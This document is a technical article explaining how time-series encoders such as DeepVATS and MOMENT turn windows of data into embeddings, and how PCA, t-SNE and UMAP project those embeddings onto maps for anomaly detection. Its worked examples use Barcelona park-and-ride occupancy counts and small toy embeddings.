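# Visualising the latent spaces of time-series models: projection tools, anomaly detection and the limits of interpretation

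## Time series, anomalies and the internal representations of neural networks

A time series is a sequence of measurements in chronological order, such as a patient's heart rate, the price of a share or the load on a power grid. Neural networks that process time series turn each stretch of data into a list of numbers, and analysts often draw these lists as points on a two-dimensional map. If the network and the map work well, similar stretches lie close together, so a recurring pattern appears as a cluster of points and an unusual stretch lies apart from the rest. Engineers and scientists use such maps to look through recordings that are too long to read line by line, and machine-learning researchers use them to find out what a network has learned.

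The number of cars in a car park is an example of a time series. Barcelona's metropolitan transport authority counts the cars at park-and-ride sites near regional train stations. Sensors at the gates add one to a counter when a car enters and subtract one when a car leaves, and the authority samples the counter every 30 minutes. *A Simple and Explainable Model for Park-and-Ride Car Park Occupancy Prediction* (Kaltenbrunner, Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) studies these counts for the first three months of 2020. At the Vilanova site, the count rises in the morning and falls in the afternoon. The average daily curve is nearly the same from Monday to Thursday and a little lower on Friday. Weekends, when few commuters come, form a separate group.

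A time series is a sequence X = (x₁, x₂, …, x_N), where x_t is what the sensors recorded at time step t. If each x_t is a single number, the series is univariate. Vilanova's count is univariate, with 48 readings a day and 4,368 over the 91 days from 1 January to 31 March. If each x_t holds several numbers, the series is multivariate. The counts from the eight car parks in the study form a multivariate series when combined, with eight counts at each time step. A multivariate series can be anomalous even when each of its component series looks normal. If drivers who normally use one car park switched to another for a day, each count might look like that of an ordinary quiet or busy day, and the change would be apparent only from the two counts together.

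### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is an observation that is unexpected given earlier data. *MSAD* (Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways to choose among anomaly detectors, sorts anomalies into three kinds.

A *point anomaly* is a single value far from all the others. If Vilanova's counter jumped to 5,000 cars for half an hour and then returned to normal, we could tell that something was wrong without looking at the rest of the day.

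A *collective anomaly* is a stretch of values that does not repeat any usual pattern, although each value may look ordinary on its own. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, when she normally does so only occasionally. In the car park, if the count passes through 150 twice every working day, a counter stuck at 150 from Monday morning to Tuesday night would be a collective anomaly.

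A *contextual anomaly* is a value within the normal range that is unusual only in its context. A temperature of 35 °C is unremarkable in a German summer but alarming in a German winter. A nearly empty car park at eleven in the morning is normal on a Sunday but not on a Monday. Vilanova had far fewer cars than usual for a Monday on 6 January 2020 because it was Epiphany, a public holiday. *Traffic congestion anomaly detection and prediction using deep learning* (2020) includes a very clear example in its Australian road data, where traffic at one station followed a weekend curve on Tuesday 25 April, Anzac Day.

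These kinds of anomaly can overlap. The holiday could count as one contextual anomaly, 48 of them in a row, or a collective anomaly one day long. Researchers also define the terms differently. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) cites one group that uses "contextual" for short segments of neighbouring points and another that uses it for points that recur with the seasons. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports that some researchers merge contextual and collective anomalies because both depend on what surrounds a value.

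These anomalies differ in the information a detector needs to find them. The value alone is enough for the jump to 5,000, but the stuck counter requires the whole stretch. The holiday requires more than the whole day's data, because a near-empty day would be normal on a Sunday, so the detector also needs the date or at least the days on either side. A method that catches point anomalies can therefore miss the other two kinds completely. This also matters for the maps, because a point on a map usually represents one stretch of data with no date attached.

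Detecting an anomaly does not identify its cause either. Sylligardos and colleagues separate anomalies that are errors, such as a broken sensor, from real events, which may be what the analyst is looking for. Vilanova had both, a sensor failure from 7 to 9 February and the Christmas holidays, which emptied it on 1 to 3 and 6 January. Kaltenbrunner and colleagues removed both sets of days by hand because they wanted to model ordinary commuting. Someone studying holidays would have removed only the February days.

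### Encoders, embeddings and autoencoders

Kaltenbrunner and colleagues also found a compact way to describe a day. They assume that arrival times follow a bell curve and that departure times follow another, both cut off at midnight. Let Φ_a(t) be the share of the day's cars that have arrived by time t, and Φ_d(t) the share that have left. The shape of the occupancy curve is then

f(t) = Φ_a(t) − Φ_d(t),

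and four numbers fix it: the centre and the spread of the arrivals, and the centre and the spread of the departures. Forty-eight readings shrink to four numbers, and from the four anyone can redraw the curve. The model's designers chose those four because they knew how commuters behave, and each has a plain meaning.

An *encoder* does a similar job without anyone choosing the numbers. It is the part of a neural network that takes in a *window*, a stretch of consecutive time steps cut from the series, and outputs a shorter list of numbers called the window's *embedding*. If each embedding has four numbers, every window is a point in a four-dimensional space, called the network's *latent space*. "Latent" means hidden, because the numbers are in a layer between the network's input and its output.

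The simplest way to get an encoder is to train an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the standard form. If the window x is one day of 48 readings at Vilanova, the encoder E turns it into an embedding z = E(x) with fewer numbers, say four. A second network, the decoder D, receives only z and produces a reconstruction of the day, x̂ = D(z), again with 48 numbers. Training measures the difference between x and x̂, often as the mean squared difference over the 48 readings, and adjusts the weights of both networks slightly to reduce it. This step is repeated with other windows many thousands of times.

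If z could hold 48 numbers, the network could copy the day's readings straight through and learn nothing. The narrow middle layer, called the *bottleneck*, prevents this. With only four numbers to represent 48 readings, the network does best by using them for whatever differs most from day to day and storing what all days share in the decoder's weights. At Vilanova, the four numbers probably capture how full the car park gets and whether commuters came at all.

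Compression tends to lose rare, brief events. Rodriguez-Fernandez, Montalvo and colleagues (2023), in *DeepVATS*, a visual tool for exploring long time series, note that ordinary autoencoders tend to smooth their input and drop outliers that are sharp peaks. Some detectors use the reconstruction error, the gap between x and x̂, as a sign that a window is unusual, but an analyst who looks only at z may miss the peak.

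The four numbers also need not be ones a person would have chosen. MIT's *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)*, a chapter of course notes, uses images of handwritten digits as an example. A sensible compression would record the digit's identity, rotation and stroke thickness, but nothing guarantees that training will find it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that in most networks individual elements do not each represent one thing in the world. It shows one unit of an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Commuters' arrival times might likewise be spread across all four numbers of z. The axes of a latent space therefore rarely have a clear meaning, and analysts interpret the space by looking at which points lie close together.

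Embeddings can come from autoencoders or from the middle layers of a network trained to forecast a series. *Universal Time-Series Representation Learning* (Trirat, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes another family of methods, contrastive learning, in which training pulls the embeddings of similar samples together and pushes those of dissimilar samples apart. All these methods can learn from raw data, without anyone marking which days are anomalous.

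### Why people draw the latent space

One reason is the length of the series. A common computer screen is 1,920 pixels wide, so Vilanova's three months already put more than two readings on every column of pixels. A sensor that takes one reading per second for a year produces 31.5 million of them, or about 16,400 per column, and a line chart of that is a solid band. Zooming in brings back the detail, but to compare the second Tuesday in January with the first Tuesday in March, the reader then has to remember one while looking at the other.

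A map of the latent space arranges data by similarity rather than time, so two similar Tuesdays appear side by side even if they are many weeks apart. Real embeddings are much longer than four numbers, too long to plot directly. *Decoding Latent Spaces* (Santamaria-Valenzuela, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the internal width of the DeepVATS network as 128 numbers, and that of MOMENT, a family of large networks pre-trained on many different series, as 512 to 1,024 depending on the version. Analysts therefore use a *projection* method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, which gives each embedding a position on a flat page but always introduces some distortion.

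The other reason is that labels are scarce. If every anomaly in a large collection of series were labelled, one could train an ordinary classifier and would not need the pictures. Trirat and colleagues explain that this seldom happens because sensor signals are harder to label than photographs. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but a sensor signal is noisy, has no obvious visual meaning, and may mean different things in different settings. They give the example of a smart factory that collects a large number of signals, of which its experts can annotate only a few. With a map, an expert can look at a clump of several hundred windows, check a handful and label the whole clump.

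*EcoLens* (2019), a system for exploring city traffic, illustrates how people work with such a picture. It shows each interval of the day as a point and joins successive points with a line, and regular weekdays form circles. One point, for 22:00 to midnight on 4 July, lay far from the others for the same hours. Its developers checked the traffic data, found far more traffic than usual around the Brooklyn Bridge, and attributed this to the Independence Day fireworks. They found the unusual interval on the map but used the traffic data and the calendar to explain it.

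In *Autoencoding Time Series for Visualisation*, Gianniotis, Kügler and colleagues (2015) were already using an autoencoder to plot time series, including the X-ray signal of a black hole and its companion star. They first summarised each series as the weights of a small forecasting model, then fed those weights to an autoencoder with a two-neuron bottleneck. The two activations served directly as plot coordinates, with no separate projection. Training rewarded the autoencoder for producing weights that could reproduce the original series, even if those weights differed greatly from the ones it received. Later tools mostly use a wide bottleneck followed by a projection, which keeps more of the data in the embedding but adds a second step where information can be lost.

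### Explaining the data and explaining the model

A map of Vilanova's days might show each day as a point, with working days in one cluster, weekend days in another, and 6 January among the Sundays. One might use such a map for two quite different purposes.

One purpose is to learn about the car park. The analyst clicks on the stray Monday, looks at its curve on the line chart, checks a calendar and finds that it was a holiday. Here the network is a tool for finding the unusual day. Once the analyst has seen the curve, the finding rests on the counts alone, so it would hold even if the network were a poor one.

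The other purpose is to learn about the network, such as whether it has formed a representation of a day off. The map cannot show this. The network was given counts without dates, and low counts on a Monday give much the same input as low counts on a Sunday, so the two points would be close together whether or not the network had such a representation. The line chart doesn't help either, because it shows only the data. Answering the question takes other tools, such as a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings to test whether they encode a given property, or an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's internal activations to see whether its output changes as predicted.

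Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues write that most research on explainable AI uses data to explain a model, whereas their tool uses "a model to explain the dataset". Freiesleben and colleagues call these two aims *model audit* and *scientific inference*, and insist that they "must not be conflated". An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against something already known, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. Freiesleben and colleagues' analysis covers networks that predict a known target from independent samples. An autoencoder has no such target and the windows of a time series are seldom independent, so the terms can be applied to time-series autoencoders more safely than the guarantees can.

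Freiesleben and colleagues want several rounds of auditing before anyone draws conclusions about the world from a model, whereas DeepVATS is meant to let an analyst explore a dataset without even knowing that a neural network produced the picture. Exploring this way seems defensible for things that appear on the map, because the analyst can check each one against the series. It is much harder to defend for things that do not appear. If the encoder smoothed away a ten-minute sensor fault, no point will look odd and nothing will prompt the analyst to check. Someone has to examine the encoder to find out what it tends to miss.

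People easily confuse studying the data with studying the model, because both use the same picture. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues list exploring the structure of the data, detecting outliers and judging how well a model captures the data together as uses of these projections. A network can handle a series well without having learned what produces it, so its latent space may not show how the world works. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, give an example from physics. Researchers trained networks on the orbits of planets, and the networks predicted the trajectories accurately, but probing them turned up no Newtonian mechanics. Posner and colleagues describe interpretability research as "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A network could likewise forecast Vilanova's count to within a few cars without any internal representation of commuters.

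## From a long series to points in a latent space

A tool such as DeepVATS cuts one long series into windows, encodes each window and projects the embeddings into two dimensions. The first two steps limit what an analyst can find, because the projection cannot recover information lost in windowing or encoding.

### Cutting the series into windows

The window length w is the number of time steps in each window, and the stride s is the number of steps between the start of one window and the start of the next. The first window covers steps 1 to w, the next covers steps s + 1 to s + w, and so on until a further window would run past the end. A series of T steps therefore gives

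N = ⌊(T − w)/s⌋ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding down and the 1 counts the window at the very start.

Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues tested DeepVATS on several artificial series, including one that covers 20 days with a value every 20 minutes, or T = 1,440 steps. They trained on windows of up to 48 steps (16 hours). With 48-step windows, a stride of 1 gives 1,440 − 48 + 1 = 1,393 windows, and a stride of 4 gives 1,392/4 + 1 = 349. A stride of 5 gives 279 windows, and none of them includes the last two steps of the series because 1,392 is not divisible by 5.

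At stride 1, neighbouring windows share 47 of their 48 readings, and every reading except those near the ends of the series appears in 48 windows. Vilanova's three months of readings would give 4,321 one-day windows, 91 of which begin at midnight. A stride of 48 would give only those 91, one for each calendar day.

DeepVATS always trains at stride 1, which yields the most windows and avoids favouring particular starting points. For drawing the map, the analyst can pick any stride from 1 to w, and a longer stride is faster and can make the picture clearer. *TimeCluster* (Ali, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier tool of the same kind, which starts with w = 60 and s = 1. That tool keeps the stride below the window length so that no reading falls between two windows.

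To check whether a network has memorised its training data, DeepVATS holds out 20% of the windows and measures the error on them. If the analyst loads a single series, DeepVATS picks these windows at random. Because windows overlap, about 96% of the held-out ones then have an immediate neighbour in the training set that differs by only one reading at each end, so a low error is weak evidence that the network will do well on new data. If the analyst supplies a separate test stretch, DeepVATS instead holds out the last 20% of the training stretch, which is a much stricter check.

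DeepVATS handles one series at a time, so it suits a long recording with repeating cycles and cannot compare the records of different patients. It could, however, treat the eight Barcelona car parks as one series with eight variables. It assumes that time steps are evenly spaced, fills gaps by linear interpolation, and can shorten a very long series by averaging groups of readings. It does not give the encoder dates or times.

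Some of these repairs can create false patterns. Vilanova's sensor failed from 7 to 9 February. If someone left those days blank, interpolation would draw a straight line from the last good reading on the 6th to the first on the 10th. The encoder would then receive three days of invented data that looked much like readings from a stuck counter. Averaging instead hides patterns. When 20 one-minute readings are averaged into one, a one-minute spike shrinks to a twentieth of its height.

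TimeCluster rescales each value x to (x − min)/(max − min), so that the whole series lies between 0 and 1. A single faulty reading of 5,000 cars in a series that otherwise never passed 250 would push every ordinary day into the bottom twentieth of that range. DeepVATS can rescale the whole dataset together, or each training batch or window separately. Rescaling each window separately removes differences in level, so a quiet day and a busy day with the same shape look alike.

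### Reproducing the whole window

TimeCluster uses a neural network only when the series has several variables. For a single variable, it projects the raw windows, treating each as a point with w coordinates.

Ali and colleagues' network is a convolutional autoencoder. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the series and computes a weighted sum at each position. The result is a new series that is high wherever the readings resemble the pattern in the weights. The network takes a window of 60 steps of three variables, 180 numbers in all. Its first layer has 64 filters of length 10, and a pooling step then keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which cuts the length from 60 to 30. Two further rounds, with 32 and then 12 filters of length 5, reduce the length to 15 and then 5. A last layer combines these 5 × 12 numbers into the 60 numbers of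 the embedding. The decoder reverses the steps, and training minimises the mean squared error over the whole window.

Ordinary autoencoders tend to smooth away sharp peaks because they are trained to minimise this error. Suppose a single variable, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is cut into 1,393 windows of 48 readings, and the reconstruction is off by 0.1 at every step. The mean squared error is 0.01. If the series also contains a spike one step long and 0.5 high, and the decoder misses it, the error rises by 0.25/48, or about 0.005, in each of the 48 windows that include the spike. Averaged over all the windows, the increase is only 0.00018. Reducing the 0.1 error by 1% would lower the mean squared error by more than reproducing the spike would.

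Reproducing the spike would also take up part of the embedding, which would have to record its height and position. Pooling makes the position harder to recover because it keeps the larger of two values without recording which of the two it was. Squaring the error makes one large miss count for more than many small ones, so a tall or frequent spike is more likely to be reproduced, although no spike can be very tall when all values lie between 0 and 1.

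### Filling in hidden values

DeepVATS trains its encoder on a different task. The software sets part of each window to zero, and the network has to work out the missing values from the rest. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues call this a masked time-series autoencoder. They took the scheme from Zerveas, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *A Transformer-based Framework for Multivariate Time Series Representation Learning*, which adapts a method that language models use to learn from missing words. The loss is

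L = Σ (x̂(t,i) − x(t,i))², summed over all (t,i) in M,

where x(t,i) is the true value of variable i at step t, x̂(t,i) is the network's output, and M is the set of hidden positions. Visible values do not enter the sum, so the network gains nothing by copying them. This removes the need for a narrow bottleneck, and DeepVATS has none. Its encoder turns a window of 48 readings into a block of 128 × 48 = 6,144 numbers.

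The encoder is a single InceptionTime network, a type that Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues introduced in *InceptionTime* (2019) for classifying time series. It has six modules in a row. Each module applies filters of lengths 10, 20 and 40 in parallel, 32 of each, so it can pick up short and long patterns at once. A fourth branch takes the maximum over a short stretch and adds 32 more outputs, for a total of 128 at every time step. The decoder is one layer with filters of length 1, so each value it fills in is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at that step. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues put the model at about 457,000 parameters.

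The same weights work for a window of any length, so DeepVATS varies the length during training, between 24 and 48 steps for the 20-day series. This makes the encoder less sensitive to the choice of w.

The choice of which values to hide has a large effect on the task. The simplest rule, *stateless* masking, hides each value independently with probability r. Zerveas and colleagues object that a network can often fill in a single missing reading by copying a neighbour or averaging the two on either side, which requires no knowledge of the series. At r = 0.15, the value they used, 72% of the readings hidden under this rule would have a visible reading on both sides. They therefore chose *stateful* masking, which hides stretches of random length, three steps on average. The visible stretches between them average 3 × (1 − r)/r steps, or 17 at their setting. For the same reason, *TimeMAE* (Cheng,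 Liu and colleagues, 2023) cuts each series into short, non-overlapping pieces and hides 60% of them.

*Future-only* masking hides the end of each window, which turns the task into forecasting. When there are several variables, a *synchronised* mask hides the same time steps in all of them, while an unsynchronised one draws a separate mask for each. If an unsynchronised mask hides Vilanova's count at eleven in the morning but leaves the other seven car parks visible, the network can learn how the counts vary together, which it would need to detect drivers switching from one car park to another. A synchronised mask hides all eight counts, so the network has to rely on earlier and later readings. DeepVATS leaves masks unsynchronised unless the analyst changes the setting.

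Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues matched the masks to tasks as follows.

| Masking | What it hides | Where it worked best | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Single values, chosen independently | Repeating patterns and anomalies | 0.5 |
| Stateful | Stretches of several steps | Dividing a series into segments that behave differently | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Future-only | The end of each window | Trends, though the maps showed them poorly | 0.4 |
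| Synchronised | The same steps in all variables | Advised only if every variable is known to take part in the pattern | Not compared |

These matches are a reasonable place to start, but there is little evidence for them. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues judged the masks by looking at maps, with one artificial and one real series for each of the first three tasks, and they changed the window length from task to task. They also hid far more of the data than usual. The default share is 0.15 in timeseriesai's *MVP (aka TSBERT)*, which documents the masking code used in DeepVATS.

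The higher share may explain why stateless masking did well despite the objection from Zerveas and colleagues. At r = 0.5, only 25% of hidden readings have visible ones on both sides, so copying a neighbour works less often. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues' own explanation is that hiding isolated steps helps the encoder register point anomalies. This is more plausible for a short disturbance than for a one-step spike. If a disturbance lasts three steps, stateless masking at r = 0.5 hides some of them but not all in three cases out of four. The visible part then helps to predict the hidden part, so training favours an encoder that registers the disturbance. A one-step spike adds no error of its own if it is visible, and can't be predicted from the readings around it if it is hidden.

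Masking also creates a mismatch between training and use, because the network trains on windows with values hidden but the map is made from complete windows. Cheng and colleagues consider this a weakness of masked training, and they use a separate encoder for the hidden pieces so that the main one receives only real data. DeepVATS uses one encoder for both hidden and visible pieces. If rescaling has subtracted the mean, a zero in its input can be either a hidden value or a reading equal to the mean.

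### Encoders trained on other series

DeepVATS normally trains an encoder for each new series while the analyst waits. A time-series foundation model avoids most of the wait because it has already been trained on many other series. MOMENT (Goswami, Szafer and colleagues, 2024) was trained on a public collection covering fields such as health care, engineering and finance. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues have since connected MOMENT to DeepVATS as an alternative encoder.

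MOMENT is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in which every piece of the input can influence every other. It takes 512 time steps of one variable, padding shorter inputs on the left, and cuts them into 64 *patches* of 8. It then turns each patch into a list of numbers. During pre-training, the network learned to reconstruct a hidden 30% of the patches. Each hidden patch was replaced by a learned list of numbers, so MOMENT can distinguish hidden data from zeros.

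The model comes in three sizes, which represent each patch with 512, 768 or 1,024 numbers. Goswami and colleagues give about 40, 125 and 385 million parameters, while Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues list 38, 113 and 346 million. The lower figures seem to fit the released models. The file for the smallest, on AutonLab's *MOMENT-1-small* download page, is 152 megabytes, which is 38 million parameters at four bytes each. The smallest model is about 80 times the size of the DeepVATS encoder, and the largest is about 760 times the size.

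The same network can have different output layers for reconstruction, forecasting, classification or producing embeddings. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues used the embedding version because it is not tied to one task. Size alone is not enough to tell how the resulting maps compare with those from the much smaller encoder.

Some of MOMENT's design choices limit what its embeddings can show. It processes each variable separately, so no layer compares one car park with another, and a later step would have to detect the change in their relationship when drivers switch between them. It also rescales every input, and Goswami and colleagues found that it cannot distinguish series that differ only by a vertical shift. If fifty abandoned cars stood at Vilanova all day, every reading would be fifty too high, but the embedding would be that of an ordinary day. MOMENT does not receive the sampling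 rate, so 48 half-hourly readings and 48 hourly readings with the same values are the same input.

Padding can exclude a few readings from the embedding. Hugging Face's *moment1 base*, a page for a converted version of the model, specifies that a patch counts towards the embedding only if all eight of its positions hold real data. A window of 48 steps fills six patches exactly, but a window of 54 steps leaves its six oldest readings in a patch with two padded positions, so the embedding omits them.

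### From a block of numbers to one point

The DeepVATS encoder produces 128 numbers for every time step of every window. For the 20-day series at stride 1, this is a block of 1,393 × 128 × 48, or about 8.6 million numbers. A map needs one point per window, so DeepVATS averages over time. If A(n,k,t) is the value of feature k at step t of window n, the embedding is

z(n,k) = (1/w) Σ A(n,k,t), summed over t = 1, …, w,

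and the N × 128 × w block becomes a table of N × 128. The converted version of MOMENT does the same with its patches.

The average does not record when a feature was active. If one of the 128 features responds to sharp rises, the same rise early or late in the window can give nearly the same average. Some information about order survives because the filters combine neighbouring readings before the averaging, so the feature for a sharp rise would not respond in the same way to a sharp fall.

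Averaging also dilutes brief events. A feature that reaches 10 for three of 48 steps and is otherwise zero has an average of 0.625, the same as a feature that stays at 0.625 throughout. A short, violent disturbance and a faint change that lasts all day can look the same in that feature, although other features among the 128 may differ. Even if masking leads the encoder to register a peak, averaging can still hide it.

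When they classify series, Zerveas and colleagues keep the order by joining the outputs for all time steps into one list. In DeepVATS, this would give 6,144 numbers per window instead of 128. TimeCluster's last encoder layer has separate weights for each of its five remaining time positions, so it can also keep track of order, but it accepts only windows of the length it was built for. Averaging gives 128 numbers for a window of any length, so the analyst can change w without retraining the network.

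Somebody also has to decide which layer to take the numbers from, and this affects what will be visible on the map. In a convolutional network, each number depends on a limited stretch of the input, the *receptive field*. For layers with filters of lengths k₁ to k_d, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give its length as

1 + Σ (k_i − 1), summed over i = 1, …, d.

With filters of length 40, each number depends on 40 steps of the series after one module, 79 after two and 235 after six. One DeepVATS experiment used windows of up to 220 steps from a recording of arterial blood pressure. After the first module, each number covers less than a fifth of such a window, and the average over time summarises which local shapes occur in it. After the sixth, a number can depend on the pattern across most or all of the window. A brief fault might stand out better after the first module, and a lasting change of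 behaviour after the sixth.

Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues chose the last layer before the decoder for DeepVATS because they consider later layers more abstract, but they report no comparison with earlier ones. That layer is also closest to the training task, since each value the network fills in is a weighted sum of the layer's 128 numbers. Those numbers will therefore tend to capture whatever helps with forecasting if the mask hid the end of each window, or with filling small gaps if it hid scattered steps.

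## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw latent points in two dimensions

A projection method reduces the 128 columns of the embedding table, which has one row per window, to two, the coordinates of a dot on the map. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the embeddings onto the plane where they are most spread out. The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, identify which embeddings are close to each other and arrange the dots to keep neighbours together.

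### PCA

PCA first subtracts the average embedding z̄ from every row. It then finds the direction in which the points vary most, and the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it. These are the two eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If W is the 128 × 2 matrix with these eigenvectors as columns, an embedding z goes to the position

y = (z − z̄)W.

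Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction, so the map shows a fraction (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁ + … + λ₁₂₈) of the total variance.

Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers per window, and five windows have the embeddings A = (0, 2, 0), B = (0, −2, 0), C = (0, 0, 1), D = (0, 0, −1) and E = (10, 0, 0). The first four are ordinary and E is unusual. The average is (2, 0, 0). After subtracting it, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 80, those of the second to 8 and those of the third to 2. The products of different coordinates add up to zero, so the directions PCA finds are the three coordinate axes. The map keeps the first two, which account for 88/90, or 98%, of the variance.

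On this map E is at (8, 0), far from A at (−2, 2) and B at (−2, −2). C and D both land on (−2, 0), although they are 2 apart in the latent space. The 98% describes the cloud as a whole, so the distance between a particular pair can still be distorted. A single unusual window can also determine an axis, as E does here. Without E, the first coordinate would not vary, and the map would show the second and third coordinates, with C and D apart.

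PCA projection can shorten the distances between embeddings but never lengthen them. Two dots far apart on a PCA map therefore have embeddings at least that far apart, but nearby dots may not be similar.

### t-SNE

Points in a latent space often lie along curved shapes, and no flat view can then keep all the near neighbours together and everything else apart. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) proposed t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which gives priority to keeping near neighbours together. "Embedding" here means the finished map, not the encoder's output.

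The method first turns distances between embeddings into *affinities*. The affinity of point i for point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖²/2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−‖z_i − z_k‖²/2σ_i²), summed over all k ≠ i.

In t-SNE, the affinity of point j to point i is the probability of choosing j as a neighbour of i when closer points are more likely to be chosen. Each point has its own scale σ_i. The user sets one *perplexity* for all points, roughly the number of neighbours each should have, and the program searches for the σ_i that gives each point that perplexity. Formally, the perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy in bits of the point's affinities. Typical perplexities are 5 to 50.

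For the five windows, a perplexity of 2.5 gives these affinities:

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.080 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.080 | – | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.185 | 0.185 | – | 0.629 | 0.000 |
| D | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.629 | – | 0.000 |
| E | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.471 | 0.471 | – |

E gets almost no probability in the first four rows, but its own row still adds up to 1. The method then combines the two directions into p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of points. E and C, which are 10 apart, get an affinity of 0.047, about three times the 0.016 for A and B, which are only 4 apart.

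Moving E from 10 to 1,000 along its axis would change almost nothing. All four of its squared distances would grow by the same amount, which cancels in the fraction, so E's row would be unchanged. Van der Maaten and Hinton combined the two directions on purpose, because if an outlier had tiny affinities with everything, the position of its dot would hardly affect the result and the dot could end up anywhere. As a result, the map cannot show how far away the outlier is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that no t-SNE map can place one point substantially far from all the others.

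The dots on the map have affinities too, with a different formula:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l.

This curve has a *heavy tail*, meaning that it falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential one. The heavy tail helps because a flat page has less room than a latent space with more dimensions. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. With the slower curve, moderately distant points can spread out on the page and still have the right affinity. If we ignore the sums in the denominators and measure latent distances in units of √2σ_i, latent points 1 apart match dots 1.3 apart, and latent points 2 apart match dots 7.3 apart.

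Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij).

t-SNE penalises drawing neighbours far apart more heavily than drawing distant points close together. A pair with p = 0.05 in the latent space and q = 0.005 on the map adds 0.115 to the sum. The opposite error, p = 0.005 and q = 0.05, contributes −0.012. It is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others. A t-SNE map is therefore more reliable about which windows belong together than about which are far apart.

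The original t-SNE program scatters the dots at random near the centre and moves them in 1,000 small steps. Each pair attracts when p is larger than q and repels when p is smaller. In the early steps the program multiplies every p by a constant, so that clusters contract into tight clumps that can move past one another. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* that this phase gathers well-separated clusters. They also show that standard t-SNE, started at random, can turn a straight line into tangled pieces. A machine that drifts slowly from one state to another could trace such a line in the latent space. The software library *openTSNE* (Poličar, Stražar and Zupan, 2024) starts from the PCA map by default, which usually puts related clusters in the same part of the page.

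### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive uniform manifold approximation and projection from topology, but the computation comes down to building a network of neighbours and drawing it. For each embedding, the program finds the k nearest others, where k is the setting *n_neighbors*. The link from i to its neighbour j has the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d_ij − ρ_i)/σ_i),

where d_ij is the distance between them and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The program picks σ_i so that the weights from i add up to log₂ k. It then merges the two directions into w_ij = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j)w(j→i). If the weights were independent probabilities that a link exists, this would be the chance that at least one of them does.

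Because the formula subtracts ρ_i, every point's link to its nearest neighbour has weight 1, the highest possible, however far away that neighbour is. E's nearest neighbours, C and D, are both at a distance of √101, yet its links to them have weight 1 and would still have weight 1 if E were at 1,000.

To draw the network, UMAP starts from a layout computed from the links themselves. Linked dots then attract each other in proportion to their weight, and each dot repels a random sample of the others. These forces reduce the cross-entropy

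Σ [w_ij log(w_ij/v_ij) + (1 − w_ij) log((1 − w_ij)/(1 − v_ij))],

where v_ij = 1/(1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖²ᵇ) is the closeness of two dots on the map. The second term directly penalises dots that are close together without a link, a kind of error that costs little in t-SNE. This is one reason to expect UMAP to keep more of the overall arrangement, although McInnes and colleagues say only that it "arguably" does.

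*min_dist* sets a and b, which control how tightly dots can pack. McInnes and colleagues consider its effect mainly aesthetic. *n_neighbors* matters more. Low values bring out fine detail but can break the map into pieces, while high values show the broad layout but blur the detail. When McInnes and colleagues applied UMAP to random points filling a cube, low values produced structure that was not in the data. They also advise care with fewer than 500 points, because UMAP's shortcuts work less well on small datasets. Vilanova's dataset, with 91 calendar days, is far below that.

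### What positions on the map mean

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Directions of greatest variance | No meaning | No meaning |
| Two dots close together | Similar along the two directions shown, perhaps not along others | Usually similar embeddings | Usually similar embeddings |
| Two dots far apart | Embeddings at least that far apart | Different, but by an unknown amount | Different, with the distance a rough guide at best |
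| Size of a cluster | Its spread along the two directions shown | Depends on the number of points and the perplexity; a poor guide to spread | Depends on the number of points and the settings; a poor guide to spread |
| Gap between clusters | At least that large in the latent space | Often thin, whatever the true distance | A loose measure of distance |

Cluster sizes mean little in t-SNE and UMAP because both methods scale distances separately around each point. A tight group of near-identical nights and a loose group of varied working days can take up similar areas on the map. Each axis of a PCA map is a defined mixture of latent features, but those features may have no plain meaning.

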